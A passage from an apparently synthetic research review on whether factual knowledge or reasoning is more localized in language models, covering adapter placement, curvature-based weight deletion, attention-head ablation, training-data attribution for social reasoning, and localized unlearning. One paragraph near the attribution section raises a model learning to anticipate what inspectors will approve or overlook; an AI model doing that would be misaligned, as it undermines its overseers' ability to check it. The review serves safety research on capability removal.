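| Behavioural rule | If an email request names no recipient, ask for one | 94.0% | 93.1% (late) |
| Causal rule | Opening Valve A lowers the temperature | 100.0% | 98.5% (middle) |
| Procedure | A device is ready only after setup, activation and verification | 82.7% | 75.6% (middle) |

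For facts, adapters on the best region reached only 58% of the score that adapters on all layers achieved, compared with at least 91% for each of the other four. If "concentrated" means that a small group of layers is enough to learn something, facts were the least concentrated of the five, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Adapters on all layers cover four times as many layers as adapters on a single region, and arbitrary pairings may need the extra capacity. When Ramnauth and Scassellati equalized the adapters' total size, the late layers were still the best region for facts, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking of regions.

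Arbitrariness can't be the whole explanation either, because the pairing of a new word with its meaning is also arbitrary, and the early layers learned those pairings almost perfectly. (Their learning was limited, since they scored 40.6% on questions that used the word in a new context, compared with 84.9% for adapters on all layers.) What the model could do beforehand probably matters more. With adapters on all layers, it chose the right action 83% of the time after a single training example per rule, but got only 2.4% of facts right after a single example per fact. The rules have answers like "ASK_FOR_RECIPIENT", which describe what the situation calls for, so the adapter mostly has to bring out something the model can already do. The model couldn't have worked out from what it already knew that Norvessa's capital is Lumo. The gap between 52% and 93% therefore partly reflects the difference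 between storing new information and selecting an existing ability, as with the adapter that made a model prefer risky bets.

The regions also don't fit easily with a simple map of where facts are stored. Tracing usually places existing facts in the first half of a network, but adapters in early layers were the worst at learning new ones (32.4%). Late adapters also beat early ones at applying facts to new kinds of question in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tested. A late adapter can presumably add an answer close to the output without using whatever facts the earlier layers store.

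Late layers were best at learning which action a rule calls for, but middle layers were much better at learning when not to take it. With middle layers, the model correctly took no action in 85.8% of cases where the rule didn't apply, compared with 64.2% with late layers. Across the five models, the choice of model explained 34% of the variation in these profiles, and the kind of material explained 25%.

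### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied a model's existing abilities rather than teaching it anything new. They used the curvature of the loss to choose which parts of the model's MLPs to delete, then looked at which abilities suffered.

Wu and colleagues also used curvature, which determines how much a small change to the weights raises the loss, but they estimated it for each weight separately. Merullo and colleagues estimated it for directions that change many weights together.

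For a single memorized passage, curvature is high, because a small change to the weights it depends on spoils the exact wording. Averaged over many texts, the curvature along that passage's direction becomes low. Suppose each of 100 memorized passages has a curvature of 10 along its own direction and 0 along the others', and all 100 have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, such as one for grammar. The average curvature is then 10/100 = 0.1 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared direction. Low average curvature can therefore mark directions that matter a lot, but only for a few texts.

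This makes curvature a way to test the argument from shared structure. The edit has four steps.

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For a weight matrix W, record the input vectors a and the gradients g, which describe how the loss would change if each output of the matrix changed.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ. Find the main directions of each average: input directions v_j with strengths μ_j, and output directions u_i with strengths λ_i.
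3. Rewrite W as a sum of rank-one pieces, W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ. Each piece connects one input direction to one output direction, and its approximate curvature is λ_i × μ_j.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

If the output strengths are 3 and 1 and the input strengths are 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. Keeping 60% of that total requires only the first piece.

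Merullo and colleagues kept 60% in the two matrices that each MLP applies to its input, in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B's 32 layers. They had chosen these layers for suppressing memorized text. The table shows how much of its original score the model retained on each group of tests.

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
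| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, allows the cleanest comparison because the two conditions differ mainly in whether the answer has to come from the model's weights. When the model had to answer from memory, its score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, its score fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%.

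Deleting low-curvature pieces hurts recall more than general damage to the model easily explains. Another method, which trains a mask to remove chosen memorized passages, hurt the prediction of ordinary text about as much, but the score on TriviaQA questions answered from memory fell only to 76.6%. This difference supports the idea that recall relies on more specialized directions than logical reasoning does.

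However, the effect on accuracy varied widely between kinds of fact. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. A fact that appears in thousands of training texts may depend on directions with fairly high average curvature. If so, the edit separates rare from common knowledge as much as it separates facts from reasoning.

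Mathematics doesn't fit the simple contrast. In one school problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model could still plan the calculation, writing exactly the same steps as the original, but it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy at counting objects also fell, from 62.4% to 39.6%, while accuracy on true-or-false expressions with "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorized small sums or needs narrow directions for precise calculation. In either case, "reasoning" is too broad a category to compare with facts.

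The result also doesn't show that facts are concentrated. An edit that deletes rarely used directions in bulk could damage a fact whether it depends on three of them or three hundred. Merullo and colleagues think that memorized text is probably highly distributed. Their experiment separates specialized weights from shared ones, and specialized weights can be spread throughout a network.

The same logic helps explain why the theory-of-mind weights that Wu and colleagues found look like a bottleneck, since averaging over many stories favours weights that the model needs for every story.

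### Separate parts for recall and reasoning?

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate groups of components for recall and reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, compared its activations on the two sets, and disabled the layers, heads and neurons that responded more strongly to one kind.

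| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring recall | −15% | −2% |
| Favouring reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate mechanisms should produce this pattern, since each kind of damage mostly spares the other ability. But with 30 questions of each kind, a 15% loss is only four or five answers. The questions also differed in more than the need to reason. One recall question was "What is the capital of France?", while the paired reasoning prompt stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is longer and contains the answer. Other reasoning questions were puzzles in which the model had to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from example sentences. Some of the components may therefore respond to the form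 of the prompt.

Fartale and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning. Their list of consistently specialized layers fits this poorly, because it has 15 recall layers, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, and only three reasoning layers, which are 1, 2 and 18. They also say in their abstract that the pattern holds in three model families, but they name only the Qwen model in their experimental set-up and describe tests on the other two as future work.

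Of the model's 784 attention heads, 239 consistently favoured recall and 219 favoured reasoning. Each group makes up more than a quarter of the heads, and the two are nearly the same size. So recall and reasoning might use partly different components without either being concentrated in fewer of them.

Bahador's small GPT-2 study reported a difference in concentration, but its evidence is only suggestive. Bahador trained the model further on medical abstracts and patched activations while it answered questions about epilepsy. Patching the final output layer restored 100% of the preference for the correct definition of an abbreviation, while patching the first MLP restored 56% of the preference for a correct medical association. These are single examples, and Bahador patched different layers for the two questions. The final output layer also directly produces the scores for each word, so restoring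 its output should restore the answer to any question, whether or not it asks for a definition.

### The case for compact abilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, make the opposite claim, that abilities can be localized and individual facts cannot. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts and applied three existing localization methods to GPT-J. With the best method, the results for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3%. (The paper attributes this figure to causal tracing in one place and to the knowledge-neuron method in another.) Zeroing the neurons found by the knowledge-neuron method lowered the answer's probability in 72.4% of cases, but zeroing random neurons did so in 82.6%. For abilities, they combined many prompts of the same type and looked for neurons that the prompts had in common. They report an overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K, a set of school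 mathematics problems.

The contrast between 37% and 96% is less informative than it looks, because lists that combine many prompts are more stable. Suppose each prompt's list contains the same ten neurons that matter, plus twenty that happen to score highly on that prompt. Two such lists share about ten of their thirty neurons, or 33%. If a researcher instead averages over hundreds of prompts, the accidental neurons drop out, and two of the resulting lists agree almost completely. To compare fairly, Huang and colleagues would have to average over hundreds of wordings of one fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also notes that models can represent the same information in many components, depending on the input. Low overlap could then mean that a fact has several locations rather than none.

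Huang and colleagues also compared prompts that shared content with prompts that shared a task. The parameters involved in a request for the answer to 1 + 1 and a request for Python code for 1 + 1 overlapped by 15.6%. The overlap was 7.3% across all the prompts that asked for an answer and 8.6% across all those that asked for code. They take the last two figures as a sign that each ability has its own parameters, although the overlap was larger between the two prompts that shared content.

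Stronger evidence for compact abilities comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know which attention heads a model needs for an ability. Testing heads one at a time, and repeating the search after each choice, would take 5,120 evaluations to find five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Instead, they switched off many random heads together, measured the score, and repeated this 100 to 400 times with different sets. They then modelled the score as

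score = baseline + sum of x_j over the removed heads j

where x_j is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fitting method, called Lasso, penalizes non-zero effects, so most of the estimates become zero. Suppose a model scores 80 with all its heads. Removing heads 1 and 2 gives 45, removing heads 1 and 3 gives 45, and removing heads 2 and 3 gives 80. The simplest explanation is an effect of −35 for head 1 and zero for the others. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

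In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the top five heads for mathematics lowered the GSM8K score by 60.5 percentage points but the average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing the top five heads for code lowered the score on a programming test by 49.0 points and the general average by 1.8. The mathematics and programming scores fell less in Llama 3.1 8B, by 40.6 and 11.7 points.

These heads are necessary for the ability but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the selected heads and removed most of the others, the model did badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, two of the five heads account for most of the loss in mathematical performance, and Nikankin and collaborators had already studied both. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't bring the two numbers together can't add them, even if everything it learned about addition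 is intact. These heads are a bottleneck for arithmetic, as position handling seems to be for false-belief stories, but they are much more specific.

This also shows how much the answer depends on what researchers remove. Arithmetic looks highly concentrated when they remove heads, but Merullo and colleagues damaged it by deleting many rarely used directions in three MLPs. These results come from different models, but they don't conflict, because a model could depend on two particular heads to fetch the numbers and a great many MLP weights to compute the result.

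Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, which many tasks need, from their count of heads that affected mathematics or code. Removing one universal head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Excluding such heads makes sense in a search for specialized ones, but it means that the five heads are only the specialized part of what the ability needs.

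They also applied the method to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found only weak localization, and no method they tried lowered the score by much. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced the score to the level of guessing, but it did the same to the score on MMLU, another multiple-choice knowledge exam. They suggest that this head deals with knowledge questions in multiple-choice form. In the larger model, the same method found a few crucial heads for mathematics but not for hazardous knowledge. This is the most direct evidence here against the hypothesis that facts are more concentrated than reasoning. Its main weakness is that the method searches only attention heads, while MLPs are the usual candidate for storing facts.

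A change in score after a head is removed doesn't show what the head was doing, or that it contained the ability being tested. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, found that removing up to three heads can even improve performance. In SmolLM3, it raised accuracy on new arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5%.

They offer one possible explanation, using a very small attention model trained on two tasks that share an input U. The model should ignore U in the first task and multiply it by 2, for example, in the second. If it has to treat U the same way in both, the best compromise is to multiply it by 1. When U is 1 or −1, this gives a squared error of 1 on each task. They prove that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head lowers the error on the first task to 0 and raises the error on the second to 4. Training produced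 the head as a compromise between the two tasks, so it is neither a store for one of them nor simply a defect.

### One fact or all of them?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing things of different sizes. Suppose a model has 2,000 units, stores 500 facts in two units each, with no units shared between facts, and uses 50 units for addition. One fact then takes up 0.1% of the model, addition 2.5%, and all the facts together 50%. A researcher who compares addition with one fact will correctly conclude that facts are more concentrated, while one who compares it with all the facts will correctly conclude that they are less concentrated.

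Real facts share units, so their total doesn't grow this simply, but the problem remains because ROME rewrites one association, while the experiments on mathematics remove a whole ability. The location of a single belief or fact is a poor guide for a developer who wants to remove a model's understanding of people. A fairer comparison matches the amount of material on each side, and there are several ways to do that.

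| What to compare | Facts | Reasoning | Evidence within one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | One capital city | One sum, or one character's belief | No direct comparison in these studies |
| Equal sets of new items | 25 invented facts | 25 invented rules | Rules needed fewer layers (Ramnauth and Scassellati) |
| The same questions | Answer from memory | Answer from a supplied text | Recall used more specialized MLP directions (Merullo and colleagues) |
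| Broad abilities | A body of knowledge | Mathematics | Mathematics depended on fewer heads (Bair and colleagues) |

None of the comparisons in the table shows that facts are more concentrated than reasoning. The second row partly measures what the model already knew, the third measures specialization, and the fourth leaves out MLPs. But the comparisons do make it unsafe to infer that factual knowledge in general is more concentrated just because one fact was edited successfully.

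None of these studies tests theory of mind. Merullo and colleagues come closest, with a set of general reasoning tests. Their edited model scored 74.7% at recognizing sarcasm, compared with 76.4% before the edit, but sarcasm can often be recognized from wording alone. Their tests of tracking objects as people swap them are more relevant, since false-belief stories seem to depend on entity tracking. Those scores barely changed, but they were close to chance before the edit (34.8% with three objects, 20.4% with five and 15.2% with seven), so they had little room to fall.

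Reasoning about people may also involve both recall and use of a supplied text, because a character's belief comes from the story and general knowledge about people comes from the weights. If the pattern Merullo and colleagues found applies here, deleting low-curvature directions would leave answers about a character's belief mostly intact but might damage less common general knowledge about people. Their edited model scored 43.7% on university-level psychology questions, up from 42.7% before the edit, so there is no sign yet that the edit removes this general knowledge.

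## Do facts and social reasoning come from different training text?

Knowledge can be concentrated in a model's training text without being concentrated in its weights, and the reverse is also possible. A model's recall of a telephone number that appears on a single web page might depend on weights in every layer. Addition appears in millions of documents, but Llama 3.1 8B seems to rely on two attention heads to bring together the numbers it is adding.

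Developers who would rather filter text before training than remove knowledge afterwards need to know which text teaches an ability. If social reasoning comes mostly from novels and advice forums, a developer could drop those and keep the chemistry textbooks. If every kind of text contributes, dropping a few kinds won't help much. Filtering can be very effective when developers know what to filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted domain for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

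### Matching gradients

The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. Retraining takes far too much compute to repeat for many documents, so researchers estimate the effect with training-data attribution, which compares gradients.

A document's gradient, g_d, lists the slope of the loss for every weight, and training on the document moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If a test question has the gradient g_q and the step size is η, then

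change in the question's loss ≈ −η (g_q · g_d)

Suppose a model has two weights, the question's gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.01. A document with the gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 6 with the question's gradient, so training on it lowers the question's loss by about 0.06 and makes the answer more likely. A document with the gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −2, so training on it raises the loss by about 0.02 and makes the answer less likely.

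Better estimates also divide each direction's contribution by its curvature. Curvature is high in directions that many other documents depend on, where removing one document changes the weights little. Suppose the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The document with the gradient (2, 0) then scores 6/10 = 0.6, while the one with the gradient (0, 2) scores 2/1 = 2, although its plain dot product is a third as large.

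### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this kind of estimate to compare facts with simple mathematics. They scored 5 million documents from the training text of two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

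For the smaller model, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The reasoning answers weren't simply missing from the sample, since lower-ranked documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For all 20 slope questions in the larger model, and 16 of 20 in the smaller one, the 100 most influential documents included code or math for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, but most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. This is the earlier argument from shared structure, applied to the training text.

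The evidence is mixed on whether factual answers draw on fewer documents than reasoning does. Individual documents usually had more influence on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, though they also say the difference in shares could be noise.

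They sampled a small part of the training text, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered a great deal for reasoning. They think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant. More seriously for this question, they calculated influence only through the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed. Models seem to track beliefs largely by matching references through attention, so the same method could miss much of how a model learned to do that.

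### A map of 576 kinds of text

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, extended the question to reasoning about people and included the attention weights. They used OLMo 3 7B, whose training text is public. A classifier sorted the web pages and PDFs in that text by topic and format. There were 24 of each, which gives 576 bins, one of which is questions and answers about social life. The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all, and calculated each bin's average influence on each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. They then rescaled the 576 averages for each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

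SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks are the social-science and STEM parts of MMLU, which mostly test knowledge. If subject matter decided the source, SocialIQA should resemble the social-science questions. It hardly does. The correlation between their profiles is 0.06, and SocialIQA's highest correlation with any of the three is 0.22. The other three correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, according to the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). (The paper elsewhere gives 0.53 as the low end, which fits its other statistics better. SocialIQA is the odd one out either way.)

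The most supportive format for SocialIQA was one the classifier labels "customer support", while for the other three benchmarks it was technical documentation. Literature and social life were supportive topics only for SocialIQA. The most supportive bin combined literature with customer support. Despite the label, it consists of short, chatty questions and answers from book clubs, averaging 245 words.

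That bin has a score of 16 for SocialIQA, where the standard deviation is 1, so it alone accounts for 16²/576, or 44%, of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. The last column of the table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published figures, of the correlations without that bin.

| Benchmark | Score of the book-club bin | Correlation with SocialIQA | Without that bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +16.0 | | |
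| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | 0.22 | about 0.37 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −7.3 | 0.06 | about 0.37 |
| MMLU, STEM | −5.8 | 0.09 | about 0.35 |

Without the book-club bin, SocialIQA would still stand apart, but by a smaller margin. Matlin and colleagues also conclude that social and STEM benchmarks differ more in reasoning than in knowledge, and this conclusion depends much more heavily on that bin. They base it on the largest topic difference in each pair, which is 0.91 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge. The 0.91 is for literature, averaged over 24 formats, and the book-club bin alone contributes (16.0 + 1.9)/24, or about 0.75. Without it, the largest difference in the reasoning pair would be 0.67, for travel, barely more than the 0.63 for knowledge.

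The bin also contains only about 34,000 documents, while literature in the creative-writing format contains 10.7 million. Sampling the bins equally shows how much a typical document of each kind helps, not how much of the ability came from each kind. The larger bin would contribute as much in total if its average document had about 1/315 of the influence of an average document in the smaller bin.

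Half of SocialIQA's top 20 bins are conversational or personal writing, and half are formal text such as manuals, tutorials and tables. The bins ranked second to eighth are all formal, starting with industrial documentation, and all seven are also in the top 20 for MMLU's social-science questions. By this measure, a developer who removed the conversational text would still keep much of the text that supports SocialIQA. It isn't obvious what a model could learn about people from industrial documentation, so these bins may support something that all the benchmarks need, such as careful reading or choosing among options.

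The map is better evidence about the kinds of web text that support SocialIQA than about where a model gets its facts. Ruis and colleagues found that different facts mostly depend on different documents, so averaging over 3,000 MMLU questions largely hides those separate sources and shows what helps with MMLU questions in general. The 576 bins also exclude the separate collections of code, mathematics, Wikipedia and arXiv papers, which are much the same sources that Ruis and colleagues found especially influential for facts and mathematical reasoning.

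### Forgetting the flagged documents

Attribution scores are estimates, so Matlin and colleagues also tested them by training a small adapter to undo what the model had learned from certain documents (unlearning). HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, describes the comparison. In each of the 24 topics, one version of the model unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence scores for a benchmark, and another unlearned 1,000 random documents from the same topic. Three repetitions gave 72 pairs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the high-scoring documents than after unlearning the random ones.

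| Benchmark | Median extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA is consistent but small. Its size is weak evidence of what a filter could achieve, since 200 documents are a negligible part of the training text and a filter could leave out millions. For ARC-Challenge, the flagged documents did slightly less harm than the random ones.

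Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the test shows that the scores can pick out documents within a topic, but not that literature or social life matters more than other topics. The test also isn't fully independent of the scores. Attribution flags a document if a training step on it should lower the benchmark's loss. Unlearning roughly reverses that step, so the same formula predicts that the loss will rise, whether or not the model originally learned the ability from that document. Training a new model without the flagged documents would be a better test. Ruis and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents.

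### Hints, faux pas and false beliefs

In a further experiment in the paper's appendix, Matlin and colleagues compared topics by having the model unlearn one at a time and testing it on ToMBench, a set of theory-of-mind questions. Unlearning documents about social life lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (interval 3.8 to 20.8) on questions about hints, faux pas and stories in which people don't mean what they say. With a second scoring method, the drop was 24.4 points. Unlearning science documents had almost no effect on these questions, and unlearning documents about social life had no clear effect on simple false-belief questions.

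This is better evidence for a distinctive source than the SocialIQA result, and the exception is informative. A model can answer a false-belief question by tracking who saw what, and it seems to use the same mechanisms for questions about photographs and boxes. To recognize a faux pas, it has to know what embarrasses people, which the story usually doesn't explain. That general knowledge could plausibly come from writing about social life, and the tracking from many kinds of text. But the result rests on three kinds of question with three repetitions each, and the unmodified model's scores on several parts of ToMBench left little room to measure a change.

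The experiment also gives reason to doubt the attribution scores. Social life did the most damage of the 24 topics but ranked only in the middle by influence on these questions, and influence and damage were essentially uncorrelated across topics. A developer who used the scores to choose a topic to filter would have chosen the wrong one.

SocialIQA's profile isn't typical of other social tests either. Matlin and colleagues computed profiles for more benchmarks, including ToMBench and one about negotiation. The book-club bin supported all six main ones, but the bins that most consistently supported social tests were mostly documentation, legal notices and academic writing. Several of these also supported the science benchmarks. The top bins for the six main tests contained less social and emotional language than the average bin. "Social reasoning" may be too broad a category to have one source,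 just as "reasoning" was too broad to compare with facts.

All these results come from one model, OLMo 3 7B. HCAI-Lab lists repeats of the unlearning test on Comma 7B and DCLM 7B, but its headline figures don't include them. Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, cautions in its article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that the findings don't amount to a simple recipe for choosing training data.

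The evidence makes it less likely that social reasoning comes equally from all kinds of training text. But the ability that matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is predicting what inspectors will approve of and what they will overlook. SocialIQA's questions about everyday situations don't test that, and the negotiation benchmark covered only what the negotiators want and believe. A model might learn to anticipate inspectors from audit reports, court records and sales manuals, which a filter aimed at novels and advice forums would not remove.

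## Does knowing where knowledge sits help to remove it?

The second part of the hypothesis is that concentrated knowledge is easier to remove. This relies on the inference that if a model keeps the Eiffel Tower's location in one small set of weights, deleting those weights would remove the knowledge. That inference has three unstated premises.

1. The model has no other copy of the knowledge and no other route to it.
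2. The weights do nothing else that anyone wants to keep.
3. The edit erases what the weights contain, rather than blocking the model from using it.

Earlier results cast doubt on the first two premises. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths for most facts. When Kwon and colleagues edited the layers used for facts, the models got much worse at mathematics. The third premise is harder to check, because a model can give the same answers whether a fact is erased or only blocked.

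Suppose two neurons in an MLP are both active, at strength 1, whenever someone asks about a certain author. The first neuron's value vector adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and the second adds nothing. A developer can erase the fact by changing the 4 to 0, or cancel it by making the second neuron add −4. The total is 0 either way. If later training on another subject shrinks the second neuron's contribution to a quarter of its size, the total stays at 0 in the erased model but rises to 4 − 1 = 3 in the model with the cancelled fact, which may then give the answer again.

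Knowledge doesn't have to be concentrated in one place to be removed. A fact that depends on a thousand weights scattered across the network would be easy to remove if someone had a list of those weights and the weights had no other function. The two attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for arithmetic are far more compact, but removing them affects every sum.

### When the right weights are known

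Localized unlearning methods first estimate which weights hold the unwanted knowledge, then train only those weights to forget it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether the localization step helps. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Since no real text mentions these authors, researchers can control what a model learns about them. The models had to forget the answers to 10% of the questions and retain the rest.

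Three existing localization methods did worse than choosing the same number of value vectors at random. The methods might have chosen the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones.

1. They trained a model on the 90% it should keep, using all its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of its value vectors and trained only these on the remaining questions. Whatever the model learned in this step had to be in those vectors.
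3. They made the model unlearn these questions by changing only the same vectors. For comparison, they repeated this with a different random 10%.

Unlearning usually also removes some knowledge the model should keep, so a comparison at one arbitrary moment can favour a method that has only forgotten less of everything. Lee and colleagues therefore measured forgetting and retention throughout unlearning and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. They also compared the models when each retained 95% of its original general performance.

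Knowing exactly where the facts were gave no detectable advantage in 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. The right vectors did better in nine and the random ones in seven. No difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3), and the average areas never differed by more than 0.007.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues trained either the right vectors or random ones to make each layer's MLP output match that of the model that had never seen the forgotten questions. The random vectors matched it about as well as the right ones, as we'd expect if one value vector can cancel another. But they didn't train the models further to see whether the answers came back, so we can't tell from their results whether the facts were erased or cancelled.

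### Targeting the lookup stage

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using facts that models had learned in ordinary training. One of their datasets covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give a false sport for 16 or 64 of these athletes, and compared the effects of training different parts of each model.

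One choice was the parts with the largest effect on the answer, according to causal tracing or a faster approximation of it. Another was the MLPs that look up the athlete's sport. To find these, the researchers trained probes to read the sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These layers correspond to the stage in Geva and colleagues' account where MLPs add information about the subject.

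Guo and colleagues expected tracing to pick out later parts of the model, which extract the answer and format it. Editing those parts might stop the model from answering one form of question about the sport but leave the sport itself represented in the activations, so the model could still answer a different question about it.

Their results support this. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the true sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy, while edits at the lookup stage left much less of that information there.

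The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup stage.

The retraining result comes from only one of their tasks. In another, they had edited all the players of one sport, so retraining on half of them would lead a model to name that sport for the rest. With CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing whichever parts were chosen, so the test couldn't distinguish between the choices. It is also unclear how much the models had forgotten. If the 20% is an accuracy, it is lower than guessing among three sports would give. That would mean the models were still giving the false answers they had been taught, which isn't the same as having no information about the athletes.

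### How both results can be right

Lee and colleagues compared two sets of vectors scattered at random through the network, so neither set corresponded to a stage of recall. Guo and colleagues compared an early stage of recall with later stages that depend on it. They also tested whether the fact came back, while Lee and colleagues measured only how well the model forgot and what else it lost.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined known locations with a recovery test in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of 1,200 invented people in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

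This let Boglioni and colleagues measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. They scored each method by AUROC, which measured how well signs of unlearning separated the forgotten groups' weights from the rest. SimNPO, a leading method that treats the unwanted answers as negative examples, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. That is barely better than chance, even though they tried several ways of measuring the changes and reported each method's best score. An oracle, which they allowed to change only the right weights, scored 0.915.

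SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle but did slightly more damage to the model's other abilities. The gap between the two methods widened when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on details of other invented people and then questioned them repeatedly. The fewest addresses came back after the oracle, more came back after SimNPO, and many more came back after two methods that try to locate the knowledge first.

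So a method can suppress an answer while mostly missing the weights that store it, as the random vectors did for Lee and colleagues. Changing those weights seems to matter more for whether the answer stays suppressed. Both earlier results would then be correct, but the evidence is mixed. For numerical details, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. The two also used different training objectives, so the choice of weights wasn't the only difference between them. A cleaner test would use the same objective twice, once changing all the weights and once changing only those that store the answer.

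The oracle benefited from having a list of the weights for the three forgotten groups. Its advantage didn't come from concentration either, because those weights made up 15% of the eligible total and were scattered across the network. None of these studies directly tested whether concentration makes removal easier, for example by storing the same facts in 1% of a model and then in 50% of it and comparing the results.

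### The best place to intervene

Even an accurate list of the weights that store a fact may not identify the best ones to train to remove it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in known parts of Qwen2.5 7B and built a method for finding them that reached an AUROC of 0.981. For each of 36 facts, they then compared unlearning in the model's own weights with unlearning in a LoRA adapter. In only 17 of the 36 cases, unlearning worked better where the fact was stored.

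LoRA was the better choice for 35 of the 36 facts in this experiment, almost regardless of where the fact was stored. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the paired design suggests, always choosing LoRA would match the storage location about half the time, which explains the near-even split. There was no recovery test, so the LoRA adapter could have been cancelling facts stored elsewhere.

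Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing weights on a version of TOFU. Random choice did better than seven of the other nine, including one meant to locate the stored facts. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings on different models. The best choice also depended on the unlearning objective. When Qian and colleagues used the same selection method with two related objectives, the two sets of weights had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143, which means they shared only about a quarter of their members.

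Judging by these results, storage location is a poor guide to where unlearning will work best in the short run. This is consistent with *LACUNA*, where the oracle's clearest advantage appeared only after further training.

### What happened with hazardous knowledge

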